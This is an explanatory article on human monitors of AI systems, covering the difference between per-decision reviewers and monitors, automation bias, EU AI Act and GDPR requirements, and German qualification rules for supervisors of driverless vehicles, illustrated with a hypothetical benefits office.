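# Human monitors of AI systems: what the law expects of them and what they can detect

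## What does a person who only monitors an AI system do?

A monitor watches an AI system at work and can correct or stop it, but the system can act without the monitor's approval. Many sources call this person a "human on the loop". Organisations use monitors where a system makes too many decisions, or makes them too quickly, for people to check each one. The monitor looks for deviations from the system's purpose, its stated limits or the performance its users expect, and intervenes on finding one. Interventions can range from correcting a single output to shutting the system down, and they include calling in someone else who can act.

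In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system decides 10,000 claims a day and pays the successful ones by default. One person watches a dashboard that shows the number of approvals, the sums due to be paid and any alerts. She can pause the system, but she does not read the claims. She could not read them all, because an eight-hour day would give her less than three seconds for each.

In the office next door, the same system only makes recommendations, and an official must approve each claim before it is paid. That official is a per-decision reviewer, more commonly called a "human in the loop". If each review takes five minutes, the second office needs more than a hundred officials, while the first has one monitor.

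### The gate and the switch

Computer scientists use "in the loop" loosely, both for people who label training examples for a learning system and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to sort such cases by the person's causal role instead of their position. A person is in the loop, or a "gate", if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, or a "switch", if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override a decision, or alter the process itself.

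A quick way to apply the test is to ask what happens if the person goes home ill and nobody takes over. In the monitor's office, the system keeps running and 10,000 decisions take effect with nobody watching, whereas in the reviewer's office, payments are delayed until someone resumes the reviews.

Whether someone is a monitor or a gate doesn't depend on her job title or her screen. If the day's payments could not leave the monitor's office until she clicked "release", she would be a gate, even if she gave the click little thought. Baum and Laux find the same distinction in a well-known scale of automation levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The two levels are only one step apart on the scale, but a human who does nothing blocks the action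 at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

A monitor who watches all day and rightly does nothing is an awkward case for a causal test. The system makes no mistakes, she never pauses it, and the payments are the same as they would have been without her. Baum and Laux accept that her watching made no causal difference to those payments, but they argue that it still served a purpose because it certified the output and meant that a defective payment would have been corrected.

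That last claim depends on the monitor. If she was looking at her phone, or would not have recognised a fault on the screen, the same payments went out without protection, and the office's records look the same as on a day when she was watching and able to spot a fault. A long run of days without an intervention is weak evidence that monitoring works, because the system may never have failed, or the monitor may never have noticed when it did.

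One person can hold both roles. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car whose driver must confirm the destination before the car will set it. The driver is a gate for that decision but only supervises the automated driving, and can take over. Acting within a process keeps a person familiar with it but makes them a poorer judge of it from outside. If the benefits monitor spends her mornings approving difficult claims by hand and her afternoons watching the totals, part of what she watches is her own work. Where an organisation cannot avoid combining the roles, Baum and Laux suggest adding a second, independent person who looks at patterns across many decisions, or building in comparisons that show disagreement with an outside benchmark.

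### When a monitor can act

A switch doesn't help a claimant once the wrong decision has taken effect. Baum and Laux distinguish three timings, and the benefits office can have all three.

In live watching, the monitor follows the system as it runs and can step in at once. For example, if the total looks wrong at eleven in the morning, the monitor can pause the system before the office sends its payments to the bank at midnight.

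In periodic review, someone reads the logs after the system has acted. If a reviewer finds on Friday that the system has underpaid lone parents since Monday, the reviewer can have the fault fixed and the office can pay the arrears, but those families have already spent the week short of money.

The remaining method is to set limits before the system goes live. The office might cap the sum the system can pay on one claim, or bar it from deciding claims where the declared income conflicts with tax records. An official would then decide the barred claims, while the monitor would watch the system handle the rest. Baum and Laux distinguish such limits from ordinary design choices because the office can revise them as it gains experience.

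Only live watching can change a particular decision before it takes effect. Periodic review comes too late for that decision, and limits are set before the decision exists, so both act on the process and whatever it produces next. Watching still counts as live after a delay of any length, provided the decision has not yet taken effect. If the office held a week's payments until Friday evening and sent them unless a reviewer objected, the reviewer would be watching live. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which treats the interval before an output takes effect as the most consequential point for oversight.

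The organisation largely decides how long that interval is. If the benefits office switched from paying claims at midnight to paying them instantly, the monitor could no longer correct the claim she was looking at before it was paid, only later ones. Some systems allow no interval. A self-driving car brakes in an emergency faster than a person can react, so nobody can usefully supervise the braking live, though people can still adjust the thresholds that trigger it.

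Pausing a system can also cause harm. A safe state is one in which people can halt a system or leave it without causing further harm. A warehouse robot standing still is usually in a safe state, but a benefits system that has stopped paying may not be, because some recipients need the money for rent.

### What counts as a deviation

A monitor must know a standard to spot departures from it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers in psychology, computing and law, describes monitoring as observing a system's behaviour and outputs against benchmarks, such as performance thresholds fixed beforehand, legal standards and professional norms. The benefits monitor has four benchmarks, and what she has to know differs a good deal from one to the next.

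The intended purpose is the easiest to look up, at least in Europe. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a system's provider develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The provider of the benefits system might be a software company, while the deployer is the benefits authority, which the monitor works for. *Article 3* defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as given in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If those documents describe a tool for claims from employees and the authority has started using it for claims from the self-employed, the system is being used outside its intended purpose, even if the dashboard shows no change.

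The documentation may warn of specific limits, such as that the system reads scanned documents badly or has no data on recent arrivals in the country. A monitor who knows these limits can check the affected claims more closely.

Comparing a system with its own past performance takes the least expertise. If the system normally approves about 80 per cent of claims and today approves 95 per cent, anyone can see that something has changed. It is harder to tell whether the change is a fault, because a factory closure or a new regulation could produce the same jump.

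Legal norms are the hardest benchmark to monitor against, and a system's past performance can be a misleading guide to whether it meets them. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent out debt notices where the two differed, often without adequate human checks. Staff had targets for the number of notices, and a steady stream of them would have looked like good performance on a dashboard. A monitor who compared each month with the one before would have found nothing wrong, because the scheme had been unjust from the start.

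The Act's main safety duties, including human oversight, apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those in certain listed categories. *Annex III* of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The benefits office's system is one of these. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives an almost identical example of a high-risk system: software that processes an application, checks it against outside databases and generates a decision on eligibility.

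Two numbers describe how well a monitor tells deviations from normal running. The hit rate is the share of deviations she flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal cases she flags. Suppose the benefits system goes wrong on 5 of 250 working days, and the monitor pauses it on 4 of those days and on 25 of the 245 normal ones. Her hit rate is 80 per cent and her false alarm rate is about 10 per cent, but only 4 of her 29 pauses were justified, and the other 25 held up a quarter of a million claims. When deviations are rare, even a modest false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms, and a manager who sees complaints about the delays may start to discourage pausing.

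### Knowing the field, knowing the system and being allowed to act

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is "systematically prepared" for the work and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. Being in the right causal position is therefore not enough. An official who clicks "approve" 10,000 times without reading is a gate but not an overseer. Someone whom a manager has put in front of a dashboard without training or a working pause button is not an overseer either. Baum and Laux also hold that overseeing is by nature a switch's role. Ordinary legal usage is looser, and the AI Act's article on human oversight includes a gate by requiring two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

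The preparation required depends on three things that are easy to confuse. Domain competence is expertise in the task the system performs, here benefits law and claimants' circumstances. System competence means knowing what this particular AI system can do, where it fails and what its signals mean. Authority is permission to intervene, with controls that work.

A former caseworker who monitors a benefits system knows the benefit rules but not how the system works. If she reviewed a full-time student's claim, she would see at once that the student should not have received a certain payment. But she may not know that the system treats a blank income field as zero, so that a broken web form will lead to many generous awards. A data analyst may know this and recognise the pattern within minutes, yet see nothing odd in the student's claim. Either of them might need a manager's authority to pause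 anything, and the manager may have neither kind of knowledge and so must rely on what others say.

People who are formally allowed to override a system may have little ability to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Client advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. An external group advised Ofqual but could not change how the algorithm was applied. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

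Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the philosophy of moral responsibility to reach a similar division. An effective overseer, they argue, needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Authority corresponds to causal power, which a mere observer lacks, as does a person whose stop button is broken. Domain and system competence belong under knowledge. Training in benefits law cannot supply the other two conditions. Self-control, as they define it, includes the ability to stay attentive, and they accept that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. According to the EDPS, the Robodebt staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the system, but their targets gave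 them an incentive to let notices through.

A monitor can also fail to use what she knows because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition that describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A per-decision reviewer with this bias approves whatever the system recommends. The bias is harder to see from outside in a monitor, because a monitor who is doing the job well also leaves the system alone on a quiet day. The benefits monitor shows automation bias if she sees approvals jump to 95 per cent, assumes there must be a good reason, and does nothing.

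Long exposure to a system can subtly weaken a monitor's domain competence. Baum and Laux imagine a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care, and whose own sense of which patients are in danger has gradually been shaped by the system's predictions. The clinician can still override an alert, but their judgement is no longer fully independent of the system, so they may miss the same patients it misses. An experienced expert is therefore not automatically a safe choice of monitor.

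### Where the role comes from

People were monitoring automated systems in this way well before anyone applied machine learning to benefit claims. In power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, computers took over continuous control, and the people who used to do it became supervisors. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, call this supervisory control. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the process through its sensors and actuators. The term is based on an analogy with a manager who gives general directions to subordinates, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

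Their simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open" as the doors begin to close. The attendant needs almost no competence, because the problem is easy to see, one button fixes it, and pressing the button needlessly delays the lift by only a few seconds. Most systems with a monitor lack at least one of these advantages, and the benefits office lacks all of them. A wrong award looks like a right one on the dashboard, the pause button stops good payments along with bad ones, and a needless pause is expensive.

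In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, a human supervisor goes through a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result to plan better. The benefits monitor does only the middle of this cycle. The provider and the authority's policy staff did the planning and instructing. She learns from the result only if someone tells her, weeks later, which claims turned out to be wrong. Because she didn't instruct the machine herself, as the supervisors of 1984 did, she has to find out what it was asked to do from documents, training or the screen.

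Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described problems even with the fuller role. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that no one has worked out how to automate. The operators end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often the hard ones, and with less practice than before. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Yet operators have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when the work demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of how a process behaves also develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. A benefits authority would have the same problem if its first monitors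 were former caseworkers and their successors had never decided a claim.

Bainbridge also considered the person who only monitors and calls a supervisor when something looks wrong. She wrote that the supervisor will be out of practice too, and that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Psychologists call the decline in detecting rare signals over a period of watching the vigilance decrement. Automatic alarms can take over some of the watching, but someone must notice when the alarms stop working. In a complex process, the monitor must also know what correct behaviour looks like, which she thought required either special training or special displays, but not necessarily years of doing the job by hand.

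Her most severe conclusion was that the monitor faces "an impossible task". If designers can fully specify a set of decisions, a computer will make them faster than a person can and take more factors into account. Nobody can then check in real time that it is following its rules. A person can at most judge whether the results are acceptable. And if the organisation introduced the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

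Only part of this applies to the benefits office. The monitor there cannot check decisions as they are made, and must judge them from totals, alerts and the occasional sample. But the authority automated its claims for speed, and a competent caseworker with a quarter of an hour can still find out whether the system got any one of the 10,000 claims right. When the totals look strange, the monitor can therefore have individual claims checked. A hospital that uses an AI system because it reads scans better than the available doctors has no one who could immediately settle whether it read a scan correctly.

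## What does European law require of a monitor and of those who appoint one?

The AI Act imposes its oversight duties on organisations and does not list tasks for the monitor. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must choose suitable people to oversee it and equip them for the work. A monitor who spends an afternoon on her phone may breach her employment contract, but she does not breach the Act.

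Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as the benefits system, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of the two main provisions on oversight, Articles 14 and 26, but it rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy.

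It also lets the Commission limit how far Article 14 and neighbouring articles apply to AI in products where product law already protects people at least as well. Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules.

### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 is mainly about design. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies particularly to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's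 other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, which suggests that a provider should not leave a monitor to catch faults it could have fixed.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as the pause button in the benefits office, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having a caseworker check fifty claims a day. By specifying such measures, a provider can in effect decide what kind of person the deployer needs.

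Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The last column below gives the kind of competence or authority each ability mainly calls for. This classification is not in the Act.

| Point | The person must be able to | In the benefits office | Mainly calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | know that the system reads scans badly, and notice that approvals have jumped from 80 to 95 per cent | system competence |
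| (b) | stay aware of automation bias | treat the jump as a possible fault, even though the system is usually right | training and attention |
| (c) | interpret the output correctly | know what an award or an alert means | disputed |
| (d) | decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse an output | send one claim to a caseworker, or undo one refusal | authority, and domain competence to choose the right outcome |
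| (e) | intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | pause payments without leaving people short of rent | authority and working controls |

This paragraph places the duty on the provider, who must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things. A provider meets point (b), for example, if its interface and instructions help the monitor to keep automation bias in mind. The Act does not penalise a monitor who gives in to that bias. The words "appropriate and proportionate" also allow the five abilities to take different forms in different systems. A tool that ranks job applicants, for instance, needs a different kind of stop button from a system that controls a gas supply.

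Stopping an AI system safely may take more than a stop button. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14, which it planned to update once the Digital Omnibus became law. The guide recommends a way to switch the system off immediately and a business continuity plan that lets the underlying process recover. For the benefits office, that plan might include a small team who can pay urgent claims by hand. AESIA also says that interfaces for overseeing AI are usually still at a very early stage of development, so a deployer should not assume that the dashboard it has bought is good enough.

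### What the deployer must do

The deployer's central duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training are listed separately, so a training course alone may not be enough. The Polish client advisers lacked authority when their managers forbade them to override the algorithm that sorted job seekers. The Act does not define support, but support plausibly includes enough time for the work and colleagues to consult. A monitor who suspects a fault in the awards to lone parents but cannot reach anyone who knows the rules for them lacks support, however well qualified she is.

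Deployers must also use the system and monitor its operation according to its instructions. The monitoring duty belongs to the organisation, so it continues when the individual monitor is off duty. Banks and other financial institutions meet this duty by following the existing rules on internal governance.

Suppose the benefits monitor discovers that the system treats a blank income field as zero, even when staff follow the instructions. Once the benefits authority has reason to think that this may endanger claimants' rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend the system. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the regulators. The Act doesn't mention the monitor here,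 but her discovery may give the benefits authority its reason to suspect a risk. If she pauses the system and a manager who knows what she found restarts it to clear the backlog, the manager may put the benefits authority in breach.

The blank fields may come from the authority's own web form. If so, the authority has a further duty, because a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A monitor who watches only the system's decisions would not see where this problem starts, so someone also has to check the form.

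Article 4 applies more broadly but requires less. It covers everyone who works with AI systems on behalf of a provider or deployer, whether or not the systems are high-risk. It has applied since February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, under the amending regulation, they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people whom the system affects. Under a new sentence, they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Legislators cited the burden on smaller firms as their reason for the changes.

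The change makes little difference to the monitor of a high-risk system. If a clerk in the benefits office uses a chatbot to draft letters and understands little about how it works, the authority can answer that it offered training and never had to guarantee the result. Once Article 26 applies, offering the monitor training will not be enough, because the article requires her to have the necessary competence.

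### Does "necessary competence" mean knowing the field?

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 defines "necessary competence" or specifies a profession or qualification. Whether the benefits authority can comply by appointing a data analyst who has never decided a claim depends on what the competence is needed for.

On one reading, the Act requires a monitor to have only the competence that her assigned part of the oversight demands. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions but are not binding, support this reading. Recital 73 refers to the competence, training and authority "to carry out that role", and recital 91 mentions in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, but not expertise in the field. Article 14 scales oversight to risk and context, and Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures.

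The Act's rule on biometric identification also requires "necessary competence, training and authority" of the people who confirm that a system has matched the right person. Their job has little in common with monitoring benefit payments, so the phrase must cover very different kinds of work. On this reading, the data analyst is competent if she can watch the totals, understand the alerts, pause the system and call a caseworker.

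The opposing argument is that nobody can interpret an output without knowing what it is about. The analyst reviewing the payment wrongly awarded to the full-time student knows that the figure on her screen is a monthly sum and that the system reported high confidence in it. In one sense she has interpreted the output correctly, but she doesn't see that full-time students are not entitled to the payment. If "correctly interpret" includes seeing that, she has failed. Point (d) raises the same difficulty, because deciding to reverse an output "in any particular situation" seems to require an opinion on the right outcome.

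This argument is stronger because oversight under paragraph 2 is meant to address risks to fundamental rights. A system can violate those rights while performing exactly as expected, as Robodebt did, and system competence alone would not have revealed the violation.

AESIA's guide contains support for both positions. Its passage on automation bias requires the people who interact with a high-risk system to be "properly trained in the business process", because they must evaluate the output and make the final decision. It suggests testing them with deliberate errors. In its example, an official must notice that a proposed amount does not fit a family's income and needs and then supply the right range, which takes domain competence. But that official decides each case, and AESIA's reason for the training does not apply to a monitor who makes no final decisions.

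AESIA wants interfaces that let both technical and non-technical people oversee the system. The non-technical overseers in its guide are aid officials and doctors, who know their field well. The technicians who monitor the same systems in operation get the same information plus technical detail. For an insulin pump, AESIA asks for an organisation whose members together cover medical treatment, the system's technical operation and the risks to patients.

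Spreading competence across several people in this way fits the text of the Act better than relying on someone who only watches a dashboard or on an expert who must know everything. Article 14 refers to the "natural persons" who carry out oversight, in the plural, and does not require each of them to have all five abilities. Baum and Laux recommend an independent reviewer as part of a layered arrangement, drawn partly from an earlier article by Laux, in which someone else checks that the organisation complies with the law. This arrangement would also let an analyst and a caseworker make up for gaps in each other's competence.

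So the reading that ties competence to the role is stronger, but only up to a point. The authority can appoint a monitor who does not know benefits law, as long as someone who does can judge the claims she refers and still has time to change them. If nobody involved can tell a wrong award from a right one, it is hard to see how anyone is interpreting the output correctly. This arrangement still has a practical weakness, because an analyst refers only the claims that seem odd to her. The student's claim probably would not seem odd, so the caseworker would never see it.

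The Commission may give an official answer, since the amended Act directs it to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, among others. Until then, a cautious deployer will read the provider's instructions closely. If they call for a qualified caseworker, the authority cannot appoint someone else, even though it is free to organise its own staff.

### When monitoring alone is enough

The AI Act makes human approval compulsory in only one kind of case. Under Article 14(5), when a remote biometric identification system identifies someone, for example from camera footage, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most damage.

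For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires effective oversight that is commensurate with the risks, but it does not require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. A monitor can provide that oversight if she understands the system and can intervene early enough to make a difference. Monitoring alone is therefore lawful under the AI Act in principle. Whether it is enough for a given system depends on how much harm a wrong decision does before anyone can undo it.

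AESIA is sceptical of on-the-loop oversight, which its guide describes as intervention after a fully automated action, with the possibility of reversing it later. The guide calls this "not particularly recommended" for high-risk uses because the effect on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. It usually recommends that a person validate each action, even where the volume is high. One of its two running examples is a system that grants aid to families, which is similar to the benefits office. AESIA wants a public official to examine these applications one by one, because the decisions matter so much to the families and don't have to be made immediately.

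The advice assumes that the monitor steps in after the event, but the benefits monitor watches live and can stop a payment before it takes effect. AESIA's objection is strongest if the office pays instantly, and much weaker if it holds decisions for a day. Its strength also depends on the mistake, since the office can usually pay an underpaid family its arrears but can't restore a tenancy the family lost in the meantime.

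Baum and Laux argue nearly the opposite, that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than an official who approves every decision without thinking about it. They cite Green and Chen (2019), who found that giving people algorithmic risk assessments can change their decisions and sometimes make them less accurate or less fair, even when those people formally make the decision.

Which side is right depends partly on how many officials review the claims. If the authority followed AESIA's advice with about a hundred officials, each could spend five minutes on a claim, and a trained caseworker would catch many errors in that time. With twenty officials, each would have 500 claims a day and just under a minute per claim, though the authority could still truthfully say that a human had approved every payment. A monitor who noticed by mid-morning that awards to students had doubled would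 probably do more good than those twenty people, although she would miss the isolated errors that a careful reviewer finds. Neither AESIA nor Baum and Laux offer measurements comparing the two arrangements, and they disagree partly about whether to expect reviewers to be careful.

AESIA concedes that a person often cannot approve every action at high volumes. It adds that the less a person can oversee a system, the more checking and governance the organisation needs elsewhere. A deployer that relies on monitoring could meet that need by holding decisions longer, sampling claims thoroughly and setting limits on what the system may decide.

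### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Organisations that comply with the AI Act must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to grant or refuse a benefit has such an effect.

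Baum and Laux observe that this wording is naturally read as requiring a gate, meaning a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect. A monitor normally doesn't have that role, so the decision is based solely on automated processing, however attentively she was watching.

But if she opens a refused claim, reads it and grants it, she becomes, as Baum and Laux point out, a necessary part of that outcome, and the decision is no longer solely automated. The other 9,999 decisions that day would still be solely automated even if she paused the whole system for an hour, because she would only have delayed them, without contributing to any of them.

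Baum and Laux criticise Article 22 because, on its wording, it depends only on whether a human was present, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires the oversight to be effective. The gap is smaller in practice. Data protection authorities in the EU do not accept a token gesture as human involvement, so Article 22 may still apply when an official clicks "approve" 500 times a day without reading. It is also not always clear which step is the decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though another company then grants or refuses the loan.

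Article 22 allows automated decisions where they are necessary for a contract with the person, where the person has explicitly consented, or where EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits authority would normally need such a law to pay and refuse claims automatically, and hiring a better monitor could not make up for the lack of one.

The safeguards also require work from someone other than the monitor. When a contract or consent authorises an automated decision, Article 22 expressly gives people the right to human intervention, to state their view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated benefit decisions would ordinarily need comparable safeguards. A claimant who objects needs an official who can review her file and decide the claim afresh, and that official needs domain competence even if the monitor does not.

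### Human involvement does not change the risk category

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, a deployer cannot avoid the Act's high-risk duties by putting an official in front of every decision. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect the classification because it cannot change a system's intended purpose or the area in which people use it. Human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. Freshfields, another law firm, reads the draft's examples as treating AI as high-risk where it materially influences decisions on matters such as access to benefits. Both benefits offices are therefore in the same category, although one has a monitor and the other has officials who approve each claim.

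Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that carry out only minor tasks within a listed area. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, explains that the kind of human involvement may help to show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already completed. A program that sorts incoming letters into folders for caseworkers, who then decide every claim themselves, might qualify. But a provider cannot obtain the exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", and under the draft, regulators should interpret the exemption narrowly.

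*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final version, and that the Commission set no formal timetable for adopting them after comments closed on 23 June 2026. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding effect.

### The draft European standard

European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-3, to give providers more detail than Article 14 offers. Germany's standards institute published the English text as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Human oversight now has its own part of the series, but eight months before the draft was published AESIA still listed it under part 1, with logging and transparency. Providers who follow the standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements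 it covers, but only if it is finished and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

DIN sells the draft and makes only its contents list public, so the headings reveal the structure without the requirements. They divide oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review, such as reading Monday's decisions on Friday
- alert-triggered intervention, in which a person responds to a signal
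- continuous monitoring, in which someone follows the system as it runs

None of these headings refers to a person approving each output. One about preventing "unreviewed identification outputs" suggests that a person must review outputs before they are used, but it appears in the part on remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) requires such review. This structure fits poorly with AESIA's preference for reviewing each decision, although the text under the headings may restrict when each category is suitable.

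The part on risk management includes a clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which follows clauses on the reaction timeframe and on selecting and documenting measures. The drafters evidently expect some high-risk systems to act too quickly for a person to step in, as emergency braking does. The heading does not show what they would require of the provider in such a case.

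The contents list is also slightly relevant to the dispute over competence. The only heading that mentions competency concerns people who review biometric matches. For other overseers, whom the draft calls "designated persons", the headings cover training material, help with interpreting outputs and testing for automation bias. Other clauses cover overload and reviewing who has which oversight assignment. If the final standard contains no general competency requirement, deployers will have to work out for themselves what "necessary competence" means in their field.

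ISO/IEC 42105, the corresponding international standards project, gives guidance on human oversight to organisations anywhere. It is not based on the AI Act, so following it would not in itself give a provider the presumption of compliance that a European harmonised standard can.

### What this means for the benefits office

Under the AI Act, the authority could keep its single monitor but would have to change her job. She now has a dashboard of totals and a button that pauses everything. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system should also be able to disregard or reverse a particular output, so the provider would need to let her or a colleague open an individual claim and change its result. She would also need caseworkers who can examine suspicious claims before the midnight payment run, and a manager who does not punish her for justified caution. In Spain, the authority should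 also expect to be asked why no official examines each application, given AESIA's advice on aid for families.

Article 26 also requires the authority itself to tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system to decide their claims or help decide them, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The monitor can use these logs to establish when a fault began and which families it affected. As a public body, the authority must also check that the system is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and it may not use the system if the entry is missing.

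When these rules apply depends on when the system entered service. Under the amending regulation, a high-risk system that was already on the market or in use before the new rules start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore run an old credit-scoring system indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone has redesigned them. If the benefits system went live in 2026 and its design stayed the same, the authority could lawfully wait until then to give its monitor the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 requires. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such grace period and already applies to every claim the system decides.

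## What qualifications do comparable monitoring jobs require?

The AI Act does not define "necessary competence", but lawmakers have set more specific requirements for people who monitor driverless vehicles, trading algorithms and self-driving machines. These requirements are evidence of what lawmakers believed a monitor must know, which may be more or less than the job takes.

### Germany asks for an engineer

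Germany's Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles in officially approved operating areas, such as a bus route through a town. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), whom section 1d of the Act defines as a person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and authorise driving manoeuvres for it.

Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a parked delivery van and can pass only by crossing a solid white line. Because this would break a traffic rule, the shuttle must propose the manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. Under section 1f, she may approve it only if she can assess the situation from those data and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. She does not steer the shuttle. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is a gate for crossing the line and a switch for the rest of the journey. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger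 someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must instead enter a safe state, which German law calls the minimal-risk condition. Most of her duties start with a signal from the vehicle, so she need not watch a video feed all day.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV; Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), the German transport ministry's ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, sets out the supervisor's qualifications in section 14. After its latest amendment, in May 2026, it still requires her to have a degree in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, or the vocational qualification of state-certified technician in one of those fields. She also needs training from the vehicle's manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle, and a record that shows she is reliable, with no more than three penalty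 points.

This list is odd for the delivery van, because deciding whether it is safe to cross a white line takes a driver's judgement, and a degree in electrical engineering adds little to that. The degree is more relevant once a shuttle has put itself into the minimal-risk condition. Before the supervisor lets the shuttle move again, she must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If a defect caused the stop, she must drive the shuttle manually until someone has properly repaired the defect. If the stationary shuttle is endangering traffic, she clears the road first and investigates afterwards from the stored driving data.

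The ordinance also lets people without an engineering qualification do the job as the supervisor's helpers. They need at least three years' work experience in transport or motor vehicles, and the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must consent. The manufacturer must retrain them at least once a year, and each course ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. Helpers who release manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually also need the right driving licence.

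A former bus driver can therefore decide whether the shuttle may cross the white line, but he must show every year that he can handle a fault. The engineer he works for also needs manufacturer training, but the ordinance does not require her to repeat it or pass a practical test. German law thus gives more weight to her diploma than to his experience, although his annual test is more direct evidence that a person can do the job.

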